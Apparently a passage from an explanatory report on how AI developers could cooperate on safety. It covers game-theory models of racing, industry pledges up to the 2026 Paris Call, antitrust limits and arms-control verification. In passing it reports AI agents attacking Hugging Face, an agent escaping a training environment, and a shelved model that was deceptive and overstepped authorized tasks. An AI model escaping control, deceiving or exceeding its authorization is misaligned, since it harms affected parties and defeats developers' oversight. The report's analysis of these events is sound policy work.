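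The bottom row is a prisoner's dilemma, named after two prisoners who each gain by informing on the other. A company that defects gets 5 instead of 4 if the other cooperates, and 2 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both companies therefore defect and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both cooperated.

Askell and colleagues use the inequality to derive five factors that favor cooperation. The table applies each one to the stag hunt in the top row.

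| Factor | What it means | Change in the example | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* is higher | None | 2/3, but companies are likelier to have it |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation pays more | *a* rises from 4 to 5 | 1/2 |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | *b* rises from 0 to 1 | 1/2 |
| Low advantage | Defecting alone pays less | *c* falls from 3 to 2 | 1/2 |
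| Shared downside | Mutual defection is worse | *d* falls from 2 to 1 | 1/2 |

A footnote in the paper swaps *b* and *c* when it lists these effects, but the inequality gives the directions shown here.

### Four ways to make cooperation likelier

Askell and colleagues recommend promoting accurate beliefs about the opportunities for cooperation. The payoffs in the model are the ones companies expect, so a company that underestimates the danger of an unsafe system, or thinks its rivals' interests are more opposed to its own than they are, may defect when it would do better by cooperating. Askell and colleagues also warn that hostile talk about AI races can be self-fulfilling.

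"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" suggests that companies work together on shared research and engineering problems, such as defenses against the misuse of synthetic media. Joint projects produce useful results and let each company see what the others are doing.

A third recommendation is to open more of AI development to oversight, for example by explaining release decisions, admitting outside visitors or paying people who find flaws. Companies can do this in small steps, so that none has much to gain by cheating at any one step.

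They also want stronger incentives to meet high safety standards, which could include public praise and criticism, fines, or early access to the newest computing hardware. Experience in other industries suggests that self-regulation works better with a regulator's backing. The American nuclear industry's self-regulation program is generally considered more successful than the chemical industry's, possibly because a government agency monitors the nuclear program and can impose sanctions.

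### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In his dissertation, Brundage argued that competition between states over AI might be a stag hunt. Because software is easy to copy, many countries can benefit from AI at once, and they could even develop it jointly. Falling behind may also be tolerable if AI helps defenders more than attackers. And countries make many decisions over time, so one that defects can expect the others to respond. Brundage and his coauthors later applied similar reasoning to companies.

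The last point can be checked with the prisoner's dilemma in the table. Suppose two companies play it repeatedly, and each will defect forever once the other has defected. Defecting raises a company's payoff by 1 in the current round but lowers it by 2 in every later round, so cooperating is better if the chance of another round is always above one third. But Askell and colleagues note that if progress is fast enough for one company to leap far ahead, the game may be more like a single round.

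The heads of leading AI companies have made statements consistent with a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote a January 2026 exchange in which someone asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These statements are weak evidence of a stag hunt, because players in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The games differ in what a company does once it is confident its rivals have stopped.

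*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the opposing view, that racing toward artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across most tasks) is each side's best choice whatever the other does. The paper counters that supporters of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

Whether companies face a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on how likely they think a disaster is. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, lets readers enter their own estimates. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose that any defection brings a 40 percent chance of a disaster that reduces everyone's payoff to zero. The value of defecting alone falls from 5 to 3, and that of mutual defection from 2 to 1.2. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which cooperation pays if *p* is above about 55 percent. If the risk were below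 20 percent, the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies with the same commercial interests could therefore be playing different games if one thinks a disaster is more likely than the other does.

### What generality does to the payoffs

Brundage writes that collective action problems in AI are "made more severe by the generality of AI systems". Neither he nor Askell and colleagues work out how generality changes each payoff, so the following is an inference from their inequality.

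Suppose first that a general model lets a company compete in ten similar markets instead of one, so that every payoff is ten times as large. In the stag hunt, the payoffs become 40, 0, 30 and 20. Cooperation still requires a *p* above 2/3, so it is no harder to reach, but each company now loses 20 instead of 2 if both defect rather than cooperate.

It affects the trust needed only if it changes some payoffs more than others, and there are reasons to expect that it does. A technical lead is worth more when it applies in many markets, which raises *c*. If AI had only breadth of application, one company might lead in driverless cars and another in drug design, but with breadth of ability, one company's model can be the best at programming, legal work and customer service at once.

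For the same reason, a careful company can fall behind in all of these markets at once, which lowers *b*. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, it also gave up sales to people who wanted the model for other work.

Generality could raise *a*, because a safe general model has so many uses that several companies can profit from the technology. The increase may be modest if competition forces companies to pass most of the gains on to customers.

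Finally, harms that spread across sectors lower *d*. A flaw in one base model can appear in thousands of products, and a serious accident could turn the public against the whole industry. But a company counts only the harm it expects to bear, so *d* hardly changes if outsiders bear most of it. A careful company may also suffer when a rival causes a disaster, which lowers *b* further.

The numbers in this table are again invented. All the general systems have a higher *a* and *c* and a lower *b* and *d* than the narrow one.

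| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow system | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | Above 2/3 |
| General system, mainly larger shared gains and harms | 6 | −1 | 4 | 0 | Above 1/3 |
| General system, mainly a costlier fall behind | 5 | −2 | 4.5 | 1 | Above 6/7 |
| General system, mainly a more valuable lead | 5 | −2 | 6 | 1 | No level is enough |

So generality alone doesn't determine whether cooperation becomes easier or harder. Brundage's claim is convincing if "more severe" means that failure does more harm. If it means that companies need to trust each other more, whether the claim holds depends on which payoffs change most, and nobody has measured that.

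His claim is better supported by the other side of the comparison, how much companies actually trust each other. If, as Brundage argued, outsiders can't easily tell what the developer of a general system intends, *p* could fall even if the payoffs stayed the same. A company that needs a *p* of at least 2/3 to cooperate will defect if it thinks its rival is only 50 percent likely to cooperate.

Developers can also reduce the cost of being careful. Filters like Fable 5's let a company sell a general model for most uses while blocking the dangerous ones, which raises *b* compared with withholding the whole model. The maker of a system whose only use is dangerous can't filter it this way.

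### More companies, repeated choices and degrees of caution

Askell and colleagues describe several limits of their model. It has only two companies, each of which chooses once between cooperating and defecting. Real companies can invest a little more or a little less in safety, neglect it without meaning to, or disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement.

The more companies there are, the more each must trust every rival. Suppose a company needs to be at least two-thirds sure that all its rivals will cooperate, because a single defector would spoil the result. With five rivals that decide independently, it would need to be about 92 percent sure of each one.

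Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race over many rounds. The unsafe option moves a player ahead 1.5 times as fast and always earns more points in the current round, but it adds to the risk of losing everything at the end. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, and two who are always unsafe can expect 68 before accounting for the risk of total loss. Mutual safety is therefore better once that risk is above about 13 percent. People who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often. The risk in this game falls only on the player who takes it, whereas a shared disaster would also harm others. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies and reports that language models play it in more extreme ways than people do.

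Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh replaced the single choice with a continuous one. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The outcome depends on the disaster risk λ, the rate *g* at which safety advances relative to the firms' top speed, the benefit α that a firm gets from its own progress, and the harm β that it suffers from its rival's. If the risk is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety, the results are:

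| Disaster risk | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only; the firms can't keep to a safe pace |
| λ between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing; racing regardless of risk is no longer stable |

Pacing means the firms let safety catch up and then advance with it. With *g* = 1/2, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1, so at a risk of 0.9, which is between them, the firms might race or pace.

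Applying this model to generality is again an inference, but it gives a similar answer. If generality doubles α, β and the risk, the limits double too, and the firms can still either race or pace. If it doubles α and β while the risk stays at 0.9, the lower limit rises to 1 and the firms can only race. A general model would make pacing harder if its profits grew faster than its dangers, and easier if the dangers grew faster.

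Fudenberg and Koh also find that, at intermediate levels of risk, pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal models until release, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. They suggest that an outside evaluator who tracks internal development could help. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous, but in their older model teams choose their safety level only once, so from that information teams learn only how close the race is. When firms can keep adjusting, each can see that the other has slowed down and do the same.

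Transparency doesn't always help, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm may believe that its rival will never stop. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes, but if it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Either can happen at intermediate levels of trust, where speeding up detection can at first make matters worse because each firm is tempted to keep going until it sees the other stop.

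Models with more than two companies suggest that the number of companies matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing the same resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. It also finds conditions in which companies race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories as they move from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits how much computing power each laboratory spends on making models more capable, the transition takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates,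 because Gan took the racing time and the 75 percent from another group's scenario and set the strength of competition to match that time. When only one laboratory follows the rule, its rivals slow down only partly, and most of the benefit is lost.

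## Joint commitments by AI developers up to the Paris Call of 2026

In the 2019 model, a promise between AI companies helps if it makes rivals more confident that a company will be careful, or if it reduces what a company loses by being careful alone or gains by defecting. Most of the promises developers made from 2018 to 2026 required little sacrifice and gave outsiders few ways to check them, so they probably raised trust only slightly.

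Joint commitments are hard to write for a general-purpose technology. In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other makers of general-purpose robots pledged not to arm them. They could promise this because arming a robot is a single use that anyone can see. A language model's developer has no single use to renounce, so AI developers have instead made promises about how capable a model may be, which tests it must undergo, or which procedures the company will follow.

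### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a unilateral promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The charter gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and left the details to be settled case by case.

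Outsiders could hardly have checked whether OpenAI was keeping its charter's promise to step aside for a rival that shared its values. OpenAI would have decided for itself whether a rival qualified, and the promise depended on a kind of forecast that experts often get wrong by years. OpenAI also stood to gain a great deal by breaking the promise. The charter defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so a company that stepped aside would give up its chance to lead in nearly every market.

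OpenAI has not announced any use of the clause. In April 2026 its chief executive published a new statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which does not mention stepping aside, as *OpenAI just changed its principles* (Desmarais, 2026) pointed out. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. The old charter was still on the company's website in June. The new statement doesn't specify what would trigger a shared delay, but such a delay would set OpenAI back much less than surrendering to a rival, so it's easier to believe that the company would agree to one.

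### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, worrying new abilities, and flaws in their models and safeguards. For example, a company that discovers a jailbreak that works on several models can warn the others before attackers use it. The agreement partly meets OpenAI's 2019 call for prior notice, although no member has to delay a release.

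A company risks very little by sharing a jailbreak, and every member benefits from the warnings. A member could still accept warnings without giving any, particularly when the flaw is embarrassing. Outsiders wouldn't know, because the exchanges are confidential. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the forum to detect Chinese companies training rival models on answers from the three companies' models. All three lose money from such copying, so this cooperation is weak evidence that they would share information that hurt their own sales.

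### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Four more companies signed later. Each company promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below them. Each also promised to publish its safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

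A threshold suits a general model because the developer doesn't have to foresee who will misuse a dangerous ability, or how. But the signatories left each company to choose which abilities to measure and where to set the threshold, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different standards. Companies also risk little by signing, since one that sets a high enough threshold may never have to hold anything back.

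Publication is easy to check. METR counted 12 companies with published policies by March 2025, compared with 20 signatories. It is much harder to establish whether a company follows its policy. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing detailed safety information at the same time. Google said it was meeting its commitments. The signatories had not set up a body to settle such disputes.

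### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some of these policies let a company change its duties in response to what competitors do. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind similarly warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

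Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. According to *Time*, it dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. It promised instead to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. The promise to match competitors becomes stricter as their safety efforts improve, but the promise to delay lapses if Anthropic falls behind.

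Clauses like these protect a company from having to stay careful while everyone else races. They might also discourage a rival from lowering its standards, if the rival would rather both companies be careful than neither. But they allow standards to fall without anyone breaking a promise. Suppose three companies each block 99 percent of dangerous requests, and one cuts its rate to 90 percent. The other two could then drop to 91 percent, letting through nine times as many dangerous requests as before, and still be more careful than the company that cut first. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether the condition is met.

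### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or biological weapons. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but made more mistakes.

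A rival is a useful tester of a general model because it has different ideas about what might go wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic also let each other publish unflattering results, which is better evidence of good faith than signing a declaration. But the risk to each was small, because the models were already on sale and neither company had to reveal how it trained them. They did not promise to repeat the exercise or to withdraw a model that did badly. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's regular access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests.

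### The plan to slow down together

By September 2026 the head of Anthropic wanted companies to go much further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that they should improve their models more slowly because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He thought an extra year or two would now be valuable, and that companies that slowed down together would not lose their commercial position.

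Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators, outside experts who get the same kind of access as employees and check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that OpenAI would match it. These evaluators could raise trust more than any earlier pledge, because they could inspect models in training as well as finished ones.

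Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has an interest in rules that slow everyone down and preserve its position, though this doesn't make the rules a bad idea.

### What restraint cost OpenAI

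In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost". On September 28, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

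OpenAI gave up sales in every field where the new model was better, as Anthropic had with Mythos Preview. The loss was limited, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The decision may also have been partly commercial, because a model that oversteps its instructions is a poor product. Still, OpenAI gave up a planned release without assurance that its rivals would do the same.

AI models can pose risks even when they aren't released. On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model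 internal doesn't make it safe.

A promise to use a model only internally would also do little to slow a race, because the company could still use the model to build the next one. Rivals who suspected this would have less reason to wait, which is the problem Fudenberg and Koh found with hidden internal models.

### The White House accord and the Paris Call

The US government preferred voluntary arrangements. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that leading developers met officials at the White House in August 2026 and left with a voluntary framework for government review of their models. Officials had no plans to publish the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), so the public can't tell what a participating company has agreed to or whether it complies.

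On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia at the meeting. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord as morally binding and says legislation could follow. Basu was more critical, summarizing the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

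The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9, at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The ten companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated the next day, also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

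Developers' two main promises in Paris were to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and to maintain ways to shut a model down, even during training and internal use. The second promise covers only operations within a developer's control, so it doesn't apply to copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Developers also agreed to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so each company can decide that a test isn't appropriate.

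All the signatories agreed to share information about serious incidents and to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Outsiders will be able to check whether the results appear, but the signatories set no deadline. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian text does not use the word. However, the signatories did not give inspectors a right of entry.

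The Paris Call carries little risk for its signatories because it contains no common limit that could force one of them to stop. For the same reason, a company gains little by breaking it. It is also a poor basis for trust between the leading developers while Google has not joined. The most useful part may be the plan for incident reports, since a company that learns how a rival's agents escaped can check its own systems for the same weakness.

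### Why good conduct is hard to prove

Any agreement to slow down would need a measure of how fast each company is progressing. METR tried to produce one in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using the company's internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

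Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could accelerate other developers. The concern is plausible, since a record of how AI speeds up research would show outsiders how fast Anthropic is moving but would also teach rivals to move faster. A company that proves its good conduct therefore risks helping its competitors, especially when the methods it reveals improve a general model at every task.

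Readers have to trust METR, which saw the data. They have some reason to, because METR also stated that Anthropic's own August risk report had understated the acceleration. But METR works with Anthropic's permission, whereas bank supervisors, to whom Amodei compares embedded evaluators, can use legal powers if a bank does not want to show them something.

### A shared limit on general ability

On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed placing limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. As Constantin explains, companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text:

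perplexity = e^L

Here L is the loss, the model's average error, so lower is better. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven or eight equally likely words.

A perplexity limit is an attempt to base a commitment on generality itself. Companies can forecast a model's loss, and therefore its perplexity, well, so they would know in advance when they were approaching a limit. They could also compare scores if they all used the same text. But average perplexity can improve smoothly while one ability jumps suddenly, as GPT-3's arithmetic did. Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model gains from tools or from more time to work on a problem. A perplexity limit would need to be combined with separate tests for hacking and biology. OpenAI did not propose an inspector, a penalty or a level for the first limit.

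### What competition law may forbid

A company can slow down on its own without any antitrust problem, but agreeing with competitors to do so is legally risky. American law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law has a similar ban. If the leading developers agreed on a release date or a maximum rate of progress, a court might treat this as an agreement to limit output, a common cartel practice.

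Governments have acted against joint restraint on technology before. In 1969 American carmakers settled a case in which the Justice Department accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. Unlike the carmakers, AI developers would be holding back technology they consider dangerous rather than technology that would protect the public, but good intentions may not be a sufficient defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the society couldn't defend its ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

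Sharing safety information carries much less antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000. Companies can still ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan.

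Generality probably makes a joint limit harder to defend. An agreement to block instructions for making viruses would affect very little legitimate trade, but an agreement to delay every more capable model would affect programmers, lawyers and hospitals. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to Constantin, Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver from the US government, and there was nobody in Europe to ask for one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissed the industry's request for an exemption as "a ruse" and proposed their own structure for safety talks. A public waiver limited to safety would answer part of their concern, but officials would still have to decide whether a delay protected the public or the leading companies.

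### Pledges as preparation for law

Critics think voluntary pledges are too weak. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call lacked enforcement power, and Karpf's objection to self-regulation applies to the White House accord as well. A company that breaks either agreement risks damage to its reputation but does not face a fine.

Defenders see the pledges as a way to try out rules before legislators make them binding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called in November for legislation on risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI self-improvement, and the overall pace of progress. He presented Anthropic's voluntary measures, including the evaluators who had already started work, as first steps toward such a law. He also argued that good practices spread even without a law, because companies copy whatever helps a rival recruit staff.

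The Seoul commitments support the defenders of joint commitments. Companies promised in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish theirs and follow them. The state can now act against a company that ignores its own framework. The Seoul commitments included no such means of enforcement. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is far too small by itself to outweigh the gain from releasing a leading general model a month early.

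## Arms control across 24 weapons technologies: how broad use affects agreements

No authority can reliably punish a powerful state that breaks an arms control treaty, so governments want to check for themselves whether others are complying. In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe published a study of how the nature of a technology affects such checks. They compared the arms control records of 24 technologies and predicted that AI would be among the hardest to limit.

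### Distinguishability and integration

Nearly all military technology has civilian counterparts, so knowing that a technology is dual-use barely helps predict whether states can control it. Vaynman and Volpe examine two more specific properties.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but a drone that photographs crops may look just like one that photographs troops. Distinguishability depends on a technology's appearance, how much its military and civilian development overlap, where and how people deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version into a weapon. When distinguishability is low, a state needs closer inspections or better intelligence to catch cheating.

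Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Vaynman and Volpe adapted the concept from economists' research on general-purpose technologies. The more integrated a technology is, the more inspectors learn that has nothing to do with the treaty. An inspector counting armed drones at an air base may also see the other aircraft there. A visit to a civilian drone factory could reveal trade secrets, or how fast the country could produce weapons in a war.

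An example with invented numbers shows why the combination is so damaging. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to a state. The technology needs one unit of inspection if it is easy to distinguish and five if it is hard. Each unit reveals secrets worth 1 if the technology is niche and 4 if it is widely used. If the technology were only hard to distinguish, inspection would reveal secrets worth 5, and if it were only widely used, secrets worth 4. The state would accept the agreement in either case. If it were both, inspection would reveal secrets worth 20, and the state would refuse.

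### The record

Vaynman and Volpe included every technology that states have used in the modern era as a weapon or a vehicle for weapons. To avoid missing any, they read every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 and histories of failed negotiations. Some technologies changed over time, so the 24 technologies produced 29 episodes.

| Type of technology | Episodes | Examples | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
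| Easy to distinguish, niche | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970, early space technology | Agreements with few problems of verification |
| Hard to distinguish, niche | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Mixed, with close inspection or a narrow ban where states did agree |
| Easy to distinguish, widely used | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, with little or restricted inspection |
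| Hard to distinguish, widely used | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 | Almost no agreements |

They call the combination in the bottom row a "dead zone", which also includes motor vehicles and modern biotechnology. The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system.

Long-range rockets became easier to limit as missiles and space rockets grew more distinct. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, the Soviets kept missiles in underground silos and launched larger, distinct rockets into space from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on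 limits. American spy satellites had also improved, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 intelligence estimate that attributed the change to visible differences between the rockets.

Warships are widely used but easy to recognize. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the size of fleets without inspections, because foreign intelligence services could see what a shipyard was building. Inspectors in the yards would have learned much more than the treaties required.

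### Nuclear plants and satellites

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their civilian plants. Vaynman and Volpe think these states could accept close inspection because inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about a country's tanks, aircraft or ships. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they did not mention wider military risks. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany had no bomb.

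Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviets wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. Only inspections could have settled such disputes. But by then the American and Soviet armed forces both used satellites for navigation, intelligence and targeting, and American companies were selling satellite services. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information inspections disclosed could create an unacceptable risk.

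Bad relations between the superpowers can't fully explain the failures. The same governments signed a missile treaty, SALT II, in June 1979 while the satellite talks were stalling. In 1987 they agreed to detailed inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty while another round of satellite talks made no progress. These comparisons hold the politics roughly constant, which makes them better evidence than the totals in the table. Still, each side may have wanted anti-satellite weapons more than the missiles it gave up.

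Vaynman and Volpe don't claim that technology alone decides the outcome. Missiles are easy to distinguish, yet the INF Treaty ended in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes.

### Whether AI belongs in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to look much like civilian AI, with any evidence of its purpose hidden in the code. To tell them apart, an inspector would need access to a system's inner workings. But if armies and companies use AI for nearly everything, states will fear that even a limited inspection could expose other weapons and products. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control military AI face insurmountable challenges.

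Vaynman and Volpe's evidence for this prediction is indirect. They left out technologies that only support weapons, such as electricity, microprocessors and communications. States had gained little from limiting these jointly, so counting the lack of treaties as a success for the theory would have been misleading. AI as a whole resembles electricity more than a missile, and Vaynman and Volpe describe it as an enabling technology, so the prediction extends their findings to a kind of technology they chose not to study. The prediction is better supported for particular weapons that use AI, because the sample included drones and cyber weapons.

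Classifying a technology also takes judgment, especially when some of its features suggest one category and some another. Vaynman and Volpe describe both chemical and biological weapons as having narrow military roles but widely used civilian counterparts, yet they class chemical technology as niche and modern biotechnology as widely used. If they had classed chemical technology as widely used too, the dead zone would include the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Inspectors visit commercial chemical plants under the convention, although chemical companies had pressed for limits on those inspections to protect their trade secrets. The convention is an encouraging precedent for AI because so much of AI's use is commercial, but AI is likely to have many more military uses than poison gas.

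### Where outsiders can see what AI is for

In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) applied the two properties to foundation models, from their training to the systems people build with them. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, used "GPT" to mean general-purpose technology. Hickey's dilemma is that the same models make a state's economy more productive and its armed forces stronger, so states will adopt them widely, and their rivals won't know whether the purpose is economic or military.

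States find it harder to show their intentions when a weapon has a broad range of abilities. Aegis, an American missile defense system, can intercept short- and medium-range missiles but not long-range ones. When the United States planned to deploy it in 2009, Russia could see that the system was aimed at Iran's missiles and posed little threat to Russia's. A more general model that predicted the paths of medium-range missiles might also predict those of long-range ones, so a system that used it would reassure Russia less. The interceptors' limited range would still be some evidence of the system's purpose.

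Hickey's main addition to the theory is that distinguishability varies between the stages of a model's development and use. It is very low for algorithms, low for training data, low to medium for computing power, medium for software and high for military hardware. Fine-tuning makes civilian and military models harder to tell apart because it can cheaply turn a civilian model into a military one.

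Computing power is the easiest to track of the things needed to train a model. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a large data center gives off heat that satellites can detect. But chips have so many uses that knowing where they are doesn't reveal what they are used for. Limits on chips would hold back hospitals as well as armies, and Hickey calls such control a "coarse tool".

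Hickey also proposes a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", named after an agreement that let states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. States would test each other's models for dangerous abilities, starting with allies. This would resemble the tests OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025, but states would be much more reluctant to share a military model. The results alone could be sensitive, for example if a model could find mobile nuclear launchers.

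### Limiting the most powerful systems for everyone

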